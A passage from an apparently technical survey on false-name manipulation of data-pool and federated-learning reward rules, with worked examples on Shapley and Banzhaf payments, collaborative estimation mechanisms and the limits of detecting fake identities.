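v(S) · sh(s, T) / Σ sh(t, T),

where the sum runs over the skills t in S. In the example, the second agent still gets 1/3 if she reports both skills. If she hides c, she gets (1/6)/(2/3 + 1/6) = 1/5. Hiding a skill removes the same amount from her own weight and from the total weight, so her share can't rise. The value to be divided can't rise either.

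Ohta and colleagues had to weaken some of the Shapley value's usual properties, including the rule that a skill which adds nothing receives nothing. Suppose skills a and b together produce a value of 1, as do c and d, and having both pairs produces no more. One agent has a, b and c, and another has d. If the first agent reports only a and b, then d adds nothing, so the rule would give the first agent the whole 1. To stop her from hiding c, the mechanism must also pay her 1 when she reports all three skills. The same argument applies to every group of three skills. Each skill belongs to three of the four groups, so the payments for all four skills would total at least 4/3, although the value is only 1.

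The new payments usually stay close to the Shapley value. In randomly generated games with 3 to 12 possible skills, Ohta and colleagues measured an average difference of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (identical payments) to 1 (completely different payments).

A data pool can't easily use this rule. The designer needs a complete list of possible skills in advance, and each skill on it must be unique. A data provider can copy or paraphrase an example, and if the pool counts the result as another skill, she gets paid for it.

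### Three ways to submit one dataset

Besides pure splits and replication, Burnat and Davidson study variant attacks, in which the provider submits altered versions of her examples. These can be paraphrases, text translated into another language and back, or synthetic examples based on the originals.

Copies can also change the model, because a learning algorithm that receives ten copies of an example may give it ten times the weight. The calculations below ignore this effect and assume that an exact copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original.

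### Data that is useful only in combination

Suppose a speech translation system needs recordings, their transcripts and translations of the transcripts. Provider A has the recordings and the transcripts, and provider B has the translations. The three together are worth 1, and any smaller set is worth 0. This is the earlier game with three necessary resources. If A submits the recordings and the transcripts from separate accounts, her Shapley payment rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and B's falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

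Burnat and Davidson use this game to prove an impossibility theorem. A mechanism that pays every reported account its Shapley value in every data-value game must pay A 1/2 in the two-account game and each account 1/3 in the three-account game. Since A can turn the first game into the second and collect 2/3 from its two accounts, the mechanism is not false-name-proof. The theorem holds even if extra data never reduces performance and every group's value is either 0 or 1.

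Replacing the Shapley value with another rule that divides the full revenue doesn't solve the problem. In their paper on skills, Yokoo and colleagues had used the same game to prove that no rule can treat equivalent agents equally, pay out the whole value and be false-name-proof. When every account is essential, the first two conditions require an equal split. A designer therefore has to leave some revenue undistributed, treat equivalent accounts differently or get information about who is behind them.

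The gain is larger when more providers are essential. Suppose n providers are all essential, so each receives 1/n. If one of them splits her data into k parts that are all essential, there are n + k − 1 accounts, and each receives 1/(n + k − 1). She has k of them, so her split gain is

[k/(n + k − 1)] / (1/n) = nk/(n + k − 1).

This is above 1 whenever n and k are both at least 2, because nk exceeds n + k − 1 by (n − 1)(k − 1).

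| Essential providers | 2 names | 3 names | 10 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.40 | 4.71 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.94 | 9.17 |

With eight providers, a manipulator using three names earns 2.40, the same as in the data pool that paid every account equally. Each additional name raises her pay by less than the one before, but with enough names she collects almost the entire revenue.

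Copying, unlike splitting, lowers A's pay here. If A submits both the recordings and the transcripts from each of two accounts, the system needs B and only one of A's accounts. B completes the system unless he is the first of the three to arrive, so he receives 2/3 and A's pay falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is the same game in which an agent gained by hiding an interchangeable skill. A provider whose data complements everyone else's should divide it into essential parts and avoid duplicates.

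### Banzhaf payments before and after rescaling

The Banzhaf value also gives A and B 1/2 each if they use one account each. If A splits her data into k essential parts, there are k + 1 accounts. Each account adds value only when all k others are present, which is one of the 2ᵏ coalitions of the others. A therefore receives k/2ᵏ in total. This is 1/2 for two accounts, 3/8 for three and 1/4 for four, so a two-way split gains her nothing and larger splits reduce her payment.

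In voting games, a two-way split leaves a player's unscaled Banzhaf value unchanged. The same holds in every data-value game, as long as a provider's two accounts together are worth as much to every group as her original account. Let C be a group of other providers, and call her accounts 1 and 2. The payments depend on what each account adds to C, both with and without the other account present. These four contributions add up to

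[v(C, 1) − v(C)] + [v(C, 1, 2) − v(C, 2)] + [v(C, 2) − v(C)] + [v(C, 1, 2) − v(C, 1)] = 2[v(C, 1, 2) − v(C)].

This is twice what her original account would have added, but the extra account halves the weight on each coalition, so the total payment stays the same.

Three names can still be profitable. Suppose a single provider has three batches of data, and the first two that the model receives add 1 each while the third adds nothing. Under one account, she receives a Banzhaf payment of 2. Under three accounts, each batch adds 1 to three of the four possible coalitions of the other accounts, and nothing to the one that contains both. Each account therefore receives 3/4, and the pool pays her 9/4 in total, which is more than the model's value of 2.

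With three necessary resources, scaling the Banzhaf payments to distribute a fixed budget made a neutral split profitable. Scaling can also make a losing split profitable. If A has three essential accounts and B has one, each account has a Banzhaf value of 1/8. The four payments total 1/2, so they are doubled to distribute a budget of 1. A then receives 3/4 instead of 3/8, more than the 1/2 she would have earned honestly. The scaled payments depend only on each participant's share of the total, and A's share rises because splitting reduces her unscaled payment by a quarter but B's by three quarters.

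### Data that overlaps with other data

Splitting and copying can also pay when providers' datasets can replace each other. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) describes two sellers with identical data who each receive half the revenue. If one submits a copy under another name, that seller's share rises to two thirds, because whichever account arrives first supplies all the value and the seller now has two of the three accounts. With k extra copies, the seller's share would be (k + 1)/(k + 2).

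The figures match those for the speech translation system, although the credit goes to the first account to arrive when the data is identical and to the last when every part is essential.

*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) reports an experiment with groups of training data of similar size. Adding a duplicate of one group left the model's performance unchanged but halved the average Shapley payment to the original group's owner. Adding a second duplicate reduced the payment to a third of its original amount.

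Most datasets overlap only partly. Suppose one, two, three and four units of data produce models worth 6, 9, 11 and 12 respectively, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. A and B have two units each, so each receives 6 by symmetry.

Suppose A puts each of her units under a separate name, without copying anything. B's contribution depends on how many of her accounts arrived before him.

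- If he arrives first, he adds 9.
- If he arrives second, he raises the value from 6 to 11 and adds 5.
- If he arrives last, he raises the value from 9 to 12 and adds 3.

B's Shapley value is (9 + 5 + 3)/3 = 5.67, which leaves 6.33 for A. When A used one account, B could arrive only before or after all of her data, so he received the average of 9 and 3, which is 6. After the split, he can also arrive between her accounts, where he contributes 5. This lowers his average, so his pay falls and A's rises.

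A pure split can reduce a provider's pay even when returns diminish. If the values are 5, 9, 12 and 12, each additional unit still adds less than the one before, and A and B still receive 6 each when A uses one account. But if A splits her data, B adds 9, 7 or 3, depending on whether he arrives first, second or third. His average is 6.33, so A's pay falls to 5.67. A provider therefore needs to know the shape of the value curve and how much data the others have to tell whether a pure split is profitable.

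If value is additive, splitting makes no difference. Suppose every unit adds 3, whatever data is already there. B adds 6 in every position, so A receives 6 under one name and 3 + 3 under two. This holds for any semivalue, because a weighted average of identical contributions equals that contribution. Shapley payments don't reward exact copies in this case either, as long as nobody else has the same data, because only the first copy to arrive adds anything, and it adds the same amount whenever it arrives.

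### Which payment rules reward copying

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves general results about copying. It assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a dataset never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. It also assumes that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original or another copy.

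Under these assumptions, a provider's total Shapley payment rises or stays the same with each additional copy of her data, and it approaches v({i}), the value of her data by itself. The reason is easier to see if we imagine each account arriving at a random moment within the same hour. Only the first of her copies to arrive adds anything. With more copies, the first tends to arrive earlier, when fewer other providers are present, so it adds more on average because returns diminish. With very many copies, one of them will almost certainly arrive before everyone else and add the full v({i}).

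Han and colleagues compare this with the Banzhaf value and with leave-one-out, which pays each account what it adds to all the others combined. In their example, a provider's data is worth 3 by itself, adds an average of 2 to one other provider's data, and adds 1 to the combined data of both other providers. The table extends their calculation to more copies.

| Accounts with the same data | Total Shapley payment | Total Banzhaf payment | Total leave-one-out payment |
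|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Very many | close to 3 | close to 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf payment stays the same with the first copy and falls with each additional one. The leave-one-out payment drops to zero with the first copy, because an account adds nothing when another account holds the same data.

The same method can test any semivalue. For an honest provider in the example, the Shapley value gives groups of zero, one and two other providers a weight of 1/3 each. After she makes one copy, the weights that determine her total payment are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so more weight falls on the small groups, to which her data adds the most. The Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 both before and after the first copy.

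Han and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a semivalue never rewards copying if and only if, for every group size p and every number of copies, copying does not raise the total weight on groups of up to p other providers. The Shapley value fails this test at p = 0 in the example, where the weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Slightly altering the copies adds little to the payment. If each variant is as useful to the other providers as the original but adds at most ε to any group that already has another version, then altering the data in k + 1 accounts raises the total payment by at most (k + 1)ε compared with exact copies. This limit applies to lightly disguised copies; a variant that gives the model new information can earn more, but it also contributes something.

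The results depend on diminishing returns. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on three classification tasks, one using data on forest types and two using images. On average, providers added less to larger groups, and copies added close to nothing. Under the Shapley value, the copying provider's share of the payments rose in every setting. But an average can hide exceptions, and some data can become more valuable when other data arrives, as in the speech translation system.

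A rule that doesn't reward copying can still let a seller harm others by copying. The two sellers with identical data each have a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If one adds a copy, its total payment stays at 1/2, but the other's falls to 1/4. With a second copy, the manipulator receives 3/8 and the other seller 1/8. Falconer and colleagues warn of spiteful sellers who would accept such a loss to reduce a rival's revenue. If the pool scales the payments up to distribute the full revenue, one copy again gives the manipulator 2/3, so even a seller who cares only about money has a reason to copy.

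### Why substitutes protect VCG but not Shapley payments

Gross substitutes make false names unprofitable in a VCG auction, but overlapping data makes copying profitable in a data pool that pays Shapley values. The two rules measure a participant's contribution at different points. The VCG discount counts only what a name adds when everyone else is already there, including the bidder's other names. The Shapley value also counts what an account adds when it arrives before the account holding the copy and before most other providers, while its data is still scarce.

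Leave-one-out is the data pool's counterpart of the VCG discount. With values of 6, 9, 11 and 12 for one to four units, A earns 12 − 9 = 3 under one name. If she splits her two units between two accounts, each earns 12 − 11 = 1, so her total pay falls by a third. With values of 5, 9, 12 and 12, splitting reduces her pay from 3 to 0. If returns diminish for every set of accounts, splitting or copying data never raises a contributor's pay under leave-one-out, for the same reason that VCG is safe when bidders' contributions diminish.

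This protection reduces what honest providers earn. In the first case, A and B would receive 3 each for a model worth 12, so half the value would not be paid to either of them. If they had identical data, both would receive nothing. The VCG discount has the same effect in an auction, but there the seller keeps the rest as revenue. A data pool that pays its contributors so little may not attract any.

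Like VCG, leave-one-out handles complements poorly. In the speech translation system, A and B each add 1 when the other is present, so even before any split the pool owes 2 for a system worth 1. If A submits her recordings and transcripts through separate accounts, each account is essential and receives 1. This doubles her payment to 2 and raises the pool's total to 3.

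## Checking collaborative learning rules that reward contributors with a better model

A hospital that shares patient records may want a better diagnostic model rather than money, and the law may prevent it from selling the records anyway. In collaborative learning, several organizations train a model on their combined data. Federated learning does this without moving the data. A server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains it on its own data and returns only the changes, and the server averages the changes into the next version.

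*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to reward contributors with the model. For example, a mediator can give everyone a copy but add more noise to the copies of those who contributed less. Few papers on such rewards analyse false names, so readers usually have to calculate the effect of extra names from the papers' formulas.

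### A second copy of the model adds nothing

A contributor who receives models under several names benefits only from the best one, whereas payments to several accounts would add up. If her three names receive models with accuracies of 70%, 70% and 80%, she uses the 80% model and ignores the others. Suppose that each name's model depends only on how much data that name contributes, and that more data never earns a worse model. Then merely dividing her data among several names can't help her, because none of them gets a better model than she would have received for contributing the whole dataset under one name.

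Splitting can do harm when the contributors are competitors. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) studies a given set of firms that declare how much data they have and lose profit when rivals get more data. In the allocation that its proof analyses, the firm with the largest declaration gets everyone's data, and the others get less the further they fall short of it. Under this rule, a firm with 60 data points facing a rival with 40 gets all 100. If the larger firm splits into two names with 30 each, the rival has the largest declaration and gets all 100.

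Extra names can still help if a rule gives something to each name, requires less from each name when there are more of them, or checks one name's report against the others'.

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes a rule that gives data to each name. Every pair of participants swaps equal amounts, up to the smaller of their two holdings. The paper proves that participants have no reason to misstate their costs or benefits, but it doesn't consider false names.

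Suppose a clinic has 100 records and a hospital has 300. They swap 100 records one for one, so the clinic ends up with 200. If the clinic enters the same 100 records under three names, and the hospital gives each name different records, the clinic gets all 300 and ends up with 400. To reach 400 honestly, it would need 200 records of its own. If it divides its 100 records among the names instead, it still receives at most 100 in return and gains nothing. The hospital can remove the reward for copying by handing out its records in a fixed order, so that every partner with 100 records receives the same first 100.

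Noisy copies of a model create a similar problem. If the mediator adds independent noise to each copy, a contributor with two copies can average them and halve the variance of the noise. If that variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data submitted, splitting a dataset evenly between two names gains nothing, because each copy starts with twice the variance. But submitting the whole dataset under both names still halves the variance.

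Some federated schemes also reward each name for things other than data. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) rewards contribution, speed and reliability. Its threat model covers poisoned updates and privacy attacks but not false names. If a participant earns 6 for her contribution and 2 each for speed and reliability, she receives 10 under one name. If she splits the contribution evenly between two names that are each as fast and reliable as the original, each name receives 7, for a total of 14.

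*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that federated systems weight participants by their number or by the sample sizes they declare. A hospital with several names could therefore also pull the shared model towards its own patients.

### Estimating an average together

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies a simple case in which the reward is an estimate. Participants want to know the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ², and each sample costs c to collect. A participant's penalty is her expected squared error plus what she spends on samples. If she works alone and collects n samples, her penalty is σ²/n + cn, which is lowest when n = σ/√c.

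Suppose σ² is 900 and c is 0.01. Someone working alone collects 300 samples and has a penalty of 900/300 + 0.01 × 300 = 6. If nine people collect 100 samples each and pool them, the error falls to 900/900 = 1 and each person's penalty is 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.

But a participant who collects nothing can still use the other 800 samples. Her error is 900/800 = 1.125 and she spends nothing, so she does better than the people who collected data. Once the pool has 300 samples, nobody gains by paying for another, so nine selfish people collect no more in total than one person would alone.

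Requiring 100 samples from everyone doesn't solve this, because people can invent them. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how a cheat can then correct the result for her own use. Suppose the 800 real samples average 50 and she submits 100 zeros. The pooled average is then 44.4. She multiplies this by 900/800 to recover 50, while the others are left with 44.4.

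The mechanism of Chen and colleagues makes the quality of the reward depend on a comparison:

1. It combines the data from all the other participants and sets part of it aside as a comparison sample.
2. It measures the gap between the participant's reported data and this sample.
3. It gives her the comparison sample unchanged, but adds noise to the rest of the others' data. The larger the gap, the more noise it adds.

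In the version by Clinton and colleagues, the variance of the noise is proportional to the squared gap between the two averages. If a participant reports 100 real samples and the comparison sample also has 100, each average has a variance of 9, so the expected squared gap is 9 + 9 = 18. If she collects only 25 and invents 75 more with the same average, her average is still only as accurate as one from 25 samples. The expected squared gap rises to 36 + 9 = 45, and the variance of the noise is 2.5 times as high.

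Chen and colleagues prove that collecting enough data and reporting it honestly is a Nash equilibrium, that no participant does worse than they would alone, and that the total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible. They assume that the number of participants is fixed and publicly known, and that all participants have equal costs.

Clinton and colleagues allow different costs and several unknown means, but also assume a fixed set of participants whose costs are public. Honesty is again an equilibrium. Under favourable conditions, the total penalty is at most eight times the lowest total possible when no participant is worse off than they would be working alone. In the worst case, this factor grows with the square root of the number of participants, and they prove that no mechanism can avoid this growth.

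They also prove that if honesty is a dominant strategy, no participant's penalty can be less than half of what it would be alone. They don't discuss false names, but the limit also applies to every false-name-proof mechanism, since honesty is dominant there too. In the example, a participant's penalty couldn't fall below 3 even with 100 participants, although the ideal would be 0.6.

Extra names might also reduce the amount each name has to collect. With M names, the ideal equal share is σ/√(cM), which is 100 samples for nine names and 50 for 36. Suppose one of the nine people adds 27 names, collects 50 samples and submits them under all 28, and the copies go undetected. If the others also collect only 50 each, there are 450 real samples, and her penalty rises from 2 to 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the others have already collected 100 each, her penalty falls to about 1.56. The trick therefore works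 only if the others don't collect less in response.

### When one person supplies both the report and its check

Checking a report against others works only if the others are honest. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that if nobody else collects data, a participant's best response is to collect none either, because the mechanism has no real data to compare with what she makes up. With false names, she can create this situation herself.

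Suppose the true mean is 50. Bea honestly reports 100 samples that average 50. Max collects nothing and reports 100 invented numbers that average 20, under one or more names. If the mechanism compares each name with all the others, the results are as follows.

| Max's names | Average of the data used to check each of them | Squared gap for each of Max's names | Squared gap for Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
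| 1 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 35 | 225 | 900 |
| 10 | 23 | 9 | 900 |

With ten names, Max receives Bea's real data with very little noise. He knows which numbers he invented, so he can discard them. Bea receives only invented numbers, and the mechanism adds noise to most of them because she appears to be the one who is lying.

If a fraction f of the comparison data repeats data that a participant made up, the squared gap shrinks to (1 − f)² of its original size. Against eight honest people with equal amounts of data, she needs eight extra names to reduce it to a quarter.

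A newer method, from *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), works for other kinds of data. It picks a random data point from the other participants' submissions, compares the share of a participant's data below this point with the share of the others' data below it, and penalizes the squared difference. For text and images, it first converts each item into numerical features. In one application, this penalty determines how much of the others' data a participant can use for her own model.

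If the designer knows the prior distribution over data sources, a version of this rule makes honesty an exact Nash equilibrium. Without that knowledge, honesty is an approximate equilibrium in which lying can reduce the expected penalty by at most ¼(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of data points on the two sides of the comparison. With 25,000 on each side, the limit is 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an experiment with 500 real sentences per participant, adding 500 sentences written by a small language model raised the average penalty from 0.0003 to 0.0011.

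These guarantees apply to a given set of more than two participants. Two people using three names between them would appear to meet that condition. The earlier calculation also applies here, because matching fabricated data submitted under other names shrinks the difference by the same factor of 1 − f.

Sim and colleagues avoid comparisons between participants by using a validation set that the mediator keeps secret. The mediator sets each source's reward to its Shapley value or another semivalue, based on how much its data helps a model predict this set. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium for Bayesian models if the sources agree on the model and expect the others to be honest. They explicitly assume that each source submits only one dataset, which the mediator can enforce by checking business registrations, for example. Without this assumption, a source could still raise its Shapley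 reward by splitting complementary data, as in the speech translation system.

If the mediator has no validation set, it can hold back part of each source's data and use it to test the other sources. Sim and colleagues found that if the mediator also tests a source on its own held-back data, the source can inflate its reward by making the rest of its data predict that part well. They therefore leave this test out of the source's reward.

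A contributor can bring the problem back by using a second name. When the mediator calculates the first name's reward, it ignores the first name's held-back data but still uses the second name's. The two sets of data can match because they come from the same source. To exclude both, the mediator would have to know that both names belong to the same contributor.

### Scoring an update against an average that includes it

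Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, analyse false names directly. They score each update by its cosine similarity to the average update, which is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. One version of their system pays each participant in proportion to both this score and their stake. The other version protects privacy by revealing only whether the score passes a threshold, and pays everyone who passes in proportion to their stake.

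Suppose 20 honest participants have an average score of 75 out of 100, 10 false names each have a score of 50, and all have equal stakes. By the paper's formulas, the false names get 25% of the rewards in the first version and 33% in the second. Sendros and colleagues conclude that hiding the scores weakens resistance to Sybil attacks whenever honest participants score higher on average.

However, this calculation gives each false name its own stake. Under both payment formulas, a single name with ten times the stake would get the same share as the ten names combined. The percentages therefore measure the gain from adding stake, not from adding names.

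The scores themselves are more vulnerable to false names because the average includes the update being scored. Sendros and colleagues trained a model to recognize handwritten digits, with ten participants in each round. An update of pure noise scored 0.12 in round 2 and 0.50 in round 10. As the model improved, the honest updates became smaller while the noise did not, so the noise made up more of the average.

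The paper's measurements also allow an estimate of the effect of a second name. In round 5, the noise scored 0.30. If two names had sent the same noise, it would have counted twice in the average, and each name would have scored about 0.55, assuming the noise was unrelated to the honest updates. They would have passed a threshold of 0.5 about five rounds before a single name could.

### A scheme that pays for new directions

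Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, propose a blockchain design that pays phone owners for training a shared model. They claim that splitting an update across false names is never profitable.

The system adds up all the updates in a round. It keeps a list of 20 directions in which the model has recently moved, and pays a novelty bonus for the part of the combined update that points in none of them. Each participating name also receives a base reward, $0.01 per round by default, and must deposit a stake of at least $10.

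Their proof that splitting doesn't pay has four steps:

1. If a participant divides her update into pieces that add up to the original, the combined update doesn't change, so the total novelty bonus doesn't either.
2. With n names, she receives n base rewards and the same bonus as before.
3. The names cost her n(S + C), where S is the stake and C is the cost of proving that a name belongs to a genuine device.
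4. If r is the base reward, splitting is profitable only if (n − 1)r is greater than n(S + C). This is impossible if S is at least r and C is above zero.

The first step is correct, but the rest of the proof doesn't support the claim. Step 3 subtracts every stake from the splitter's payoff, but the comparison subtracts none from an honest participant's, although she has to deposit one too. With this corrected, splitting earns more than participating honestly if r is greater than S + C.

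The proof also counts the whole stake as a cost. If the participant gets it back, she loses only the interest she could have earned elsewhere. Onobhayedo and Oamen count only this interest in another proof, about people who resubmit old updates, and put it at about 0.01 dollars per round. But at 5% a year, with a round every two hours, the interest on 10 dollars is only about 0.0001 dollars per round. The base reward is almost 90 times as much, so only the cost of the device check could make an extra name unprofitable, and the proof assumes only that this cost is above zero.

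Even if the system never returned the stake, the participant would pay it once and collect the base reward every round. She would recover 10 dollars after 1,000 rounds, or 83 days.

Removing the base reward would not be enough, because the proof omits the quality payment, which is the largest. In the paper's sample round, 10,000 contributors share $700: $100 in base rewards, $39.60 in novelty bonuses and $560.40 for quality. If an extra name received an average share of all three, it would earn $0.07 per round and recover even a lost stake in 12 days.

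Splitting can also increase a participant's share of the novelty bonus, which the rule in the paper's appendix divides in proportion to the length of each name's update. Suppose her update is (0.6, 0), where the numbers are movements in two perpendicular directions. She can split it between two names as (0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.4). The pieces still add up to (0.6, 0), but each has length 0.5, so their total length is 1. If there is one other participant, whose update has length 0.6, the splitter's share of the bonus rises from 50% to 62.5%.

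The pieces can be longer in total than the original. This point appears in the appendix but not in the final comparison. Measuring each piece only along the direction of the combined update would remove this gain. If that direction is (1, 0), each piece counts as 0.3 and together they count as 0.6, the same as the original update.

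## Trying to detect false names

If a designer knew which identities belonged to the same participant, she could merge them and run an ordinary mechanism. Detection is the attempt to infer this from what the identities submit, and perhaps from their account records. A detector's catch rate is the share of false names it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest identities it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags everyone has a perfect catch rate.

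### Bids that two honest people could have made

In the VCG example where splitting cut the price of two goods from 12 to 10, the auctioneer receives the same bids as in Yokoo and colleagues' example with three honest bidders. A test based only on the bids must therefore give the same result in both cases. If it flags the splitter, it also flags two of the honest bidders, and an auctioneer who then treated those two as one bidder would charge them 12 instead of 10.

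An auctioneer who thinks splitting is common may still suspect such bids, but she is then relying on a guess about how often people cheat. Acting on that suspicion can hurt honest bidders, as in the Matsuo mechanism, where the grouping of suspicious winners made an honest bidder lose her good.

### Data divided at random

A dataset contains far more detail than a bid, but that detail may not reveal that two accounts have the same owner. Suppose a provider has 200 examples, each drawn independently from the same distribution. She divides them without regard to their content, putting the odd-numbered examples in one account and the even-numbered ones in another. The two accounts' data are then statistically identical to those of two honest providers who each independently draw 100 examples from that distribution, so no test of the data alone can distinguish the two cases.

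Let p(x) be the probability of drawing example x. The probability of drawing her 200 examples is the product of their separate probabilities. Dividing them by position only sorts the factors into two groups:

[p(x₁) · p(x₃) · … · p(x₁₉₉)] × [p(x₂) · p(x₄) · … · p(x₂₀₀)].

A provider who splits data across two accounts is exactly as likely to submit a given pair of datasets as two honest providers are, so any test flags splitters and honest pairs equally often. For example, if a test flags two accounts whenever their average text lengths are within 1% of each other, and 30% of honest pairs are that close, it catches 30% of splitters. More data or a better algorithm can't help, because this is true of every possible calculation on the two datasets.

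This comparison assumes that honest providers have 100 examples each. If they each had 200, the two smaller accounts would stand out, but a pool that acted on this would also have to suspect any genuine small provider.

Burnat and Davidson point out that when one provider submits the same dataset from two accounts, the report is identical to one from two independent providers who happen to submit the same data. They add that a rule can still resist copying by dividing a single payment equally between the accounts, which doesn't require knowing who owns them.

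### Shared sources and habits

Real datasets are rarely independent draws from one common distribution. A provider's photographs may all come from one camera, or her labels may repeat the same mistake. Such traits can connect two accounts even if the accounts have no examples in common. They are weaker evidence of a false name when separate, honest providers often share them.

Suppose hospitals submit scans that reveal the model of the scanner, and each hospital has one scanner. A test that flags any two accounts with the same model catches every hospital that splits its scans between two accounts, but it also flags some pairs of honest hospitals. If ten models are equally common, the probability that it flags an honest pair is 10 × (1/10)², or 10%. If one model has 60% of the market and four others have 10% each, the probability is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 40%.

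A detector can improve by giving more weight to matches on rare traits. If a share s of hospitals use a certain model, two accounts with one owner both show it with probability s, while two honest hospitals both show it with probability s². A match therefore multiplies the odds of a common owner by 1/s. That factor is 10 for a model with a 10% share, but only about 1.7 for the model with a 60% share.

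Honest providers can share even unusual traits, for instance because they hired the same labelling firm or bought equipment from the same supplier. One owner's accounts can also look quite different. In the speech translation example, provider A gained by putting recordings under one name and transcripts under another. A test for similar files would find little to connect the two names, and two honest specialists could have submitted the same material.

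### What similarity tests can catch

Burnat and Davidson separate evidence in the examples, such as matching file fingerprints, paraphrases and similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an item's content), from evidence about ownership, such as linked accounts, patterns of behaviour, licence records and identity checks. Copies leave evidence in the examples, but pure splits repeat nothing, so catching them generally requires evidence about ownership.

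In their experiments, eight providers had 60 examples each, and one of them used extra names. The payment rule grouped examples that the detector had linked and treated each group as one contributor. The table gives the average split gain over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | No grouping | Grouping by similarity | Grouping by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
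| Pure split into three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The similarity test worked as well as a perfect list of owners against copies, but did nothing against pure splits. Identifiers that recorded the source of each example gave the same results. They missed pure splits because a pure split sends examples with different identifiers to different accounts. An identifier for the provider or the licence would have connected those accounts.

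Relaxing the similarity test didn't help with pure splits either. At the loosest threshold, the split gain rose to 1.84 because the detector started linking independent providers.

Even for copies, the right similarity threshold depends on the data. Burnat and Davidson measured the cosine similarity of embeddings and made near-copies by adding a little random noise. For photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from copying. For news articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below removed it, while higher ones let the gain rise as high as 1.78. The noise barely changed the photographs' embeddings, but it lowered the similarity between an article and its near-copy to about 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 missed many of the copied articles.

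Thresholds can also be too loose, partly because links form chains. If A's example resembles B's and B's resembles C's, the detector puts all three providers in one group, even if A's and C's examples have little in common. With enough weak links, most providers end up in a single group.

A designer can estimate a safe range of thresholds in advance by simulating these chains and measuring how similar near-copies are to their originals. Burnat and Davidson did this for a new image collection and predicted that thresholds of 0.78 and above would work. In the later test, the split gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and 0.999 at 0.80 and above. This is good evidence that the method can work for a known kind of alteration, but weaker evidence that it would work against providers who adapt to the detector, since the manipulations in the benchmark followed fixed templates.

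### What privacy protections hide

In federated learning, the examples stay with the participants, so the server can't search them for copies, but it can compare the model updates that participants return. If two accounts train on the same data in the same way, their updates will be nearly identical. The server can therefore give less weight to accounts whose updates repeatedly point in the same direction as each other's.

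Reducing the weight of similar updates works best when a manipulator's accounts behave alike and honest participants differ. Two honest clinics with similar patients may also send similar updates, and reducing their weight would make the model worse for those patients. Random pure splits remain undetectable, because if two datasets have the same joint distribution as those of an honest pair, so do the updates that the accounts calculate from them.

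Many federated systems also hide individual updates from the server, because an update can reveal private information about the data behind it. With secure aggregation, each participant adds a random mask to its update, and the masks cancel out in the total. Suppose three updates are 3, 3 and 5, and the masks are 40, −15 and −25. The server receives 43, −12 and −20. These add up to the correct total of 11, but they don't reveal that two of the updates were equal.

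Other systems add noise that doesn't cancel out. If two identical updates have many dimensions and each receives independent noise k times as long as the update, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 1/(1 + k²), or about 0.1 when k is 3. The noise also reduces the similarity between honest participants' updates, so the detector has to tell fake identities from honest participants by much smaller differences in similarity.

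The designer can collect other evidence, such as records of where each example came from, but Burnat and Davidson note that this reduces providers' privacy. A hospital that joined a federated system to avoid disclosing its records may not accept that.

### When most accusations are wrong

Even a detector with low error rates can flag more honest accounts than false ones if false names are rare. Suppose a cryptocurrency project plans to give free tokens to 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are false. Its detector catches 90% of false accounts and flags 5% of honest ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 false accounts and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are false.

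If each account was due $100 in tokens, excluding the flagged accounts would deny $9,000 to manipulators and $49,500 to honest users. If the project announced finding 585 false accounts, it would overstate the true number almost sixfold. Counts of flagged accounts are therefore poor evidence of how common false names are, unless someone has independently verified who owns the accounts.

In general, if a share q of accounts is false, the catch rate is t and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flagged accounts that are false is

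qt / [qt + (1 − q)f].

The table applies this to 10,000 accounts with a catch rate of 90%.

| False accounts | False-alarm rate | False accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

For random pure splits, t equals f and the formula reduces to q, so a test that examines only the data does no better than picking accounts at random.

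Requiring a second piece of evidence can help a great deal. If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 81 false accounts and about 25 honest ones fail both tests, so 77% of these accounts are false. But the errors may well be related. Students in one dormitory could share an internet address and also sign up on the same evening because they told each other about the giveaway.

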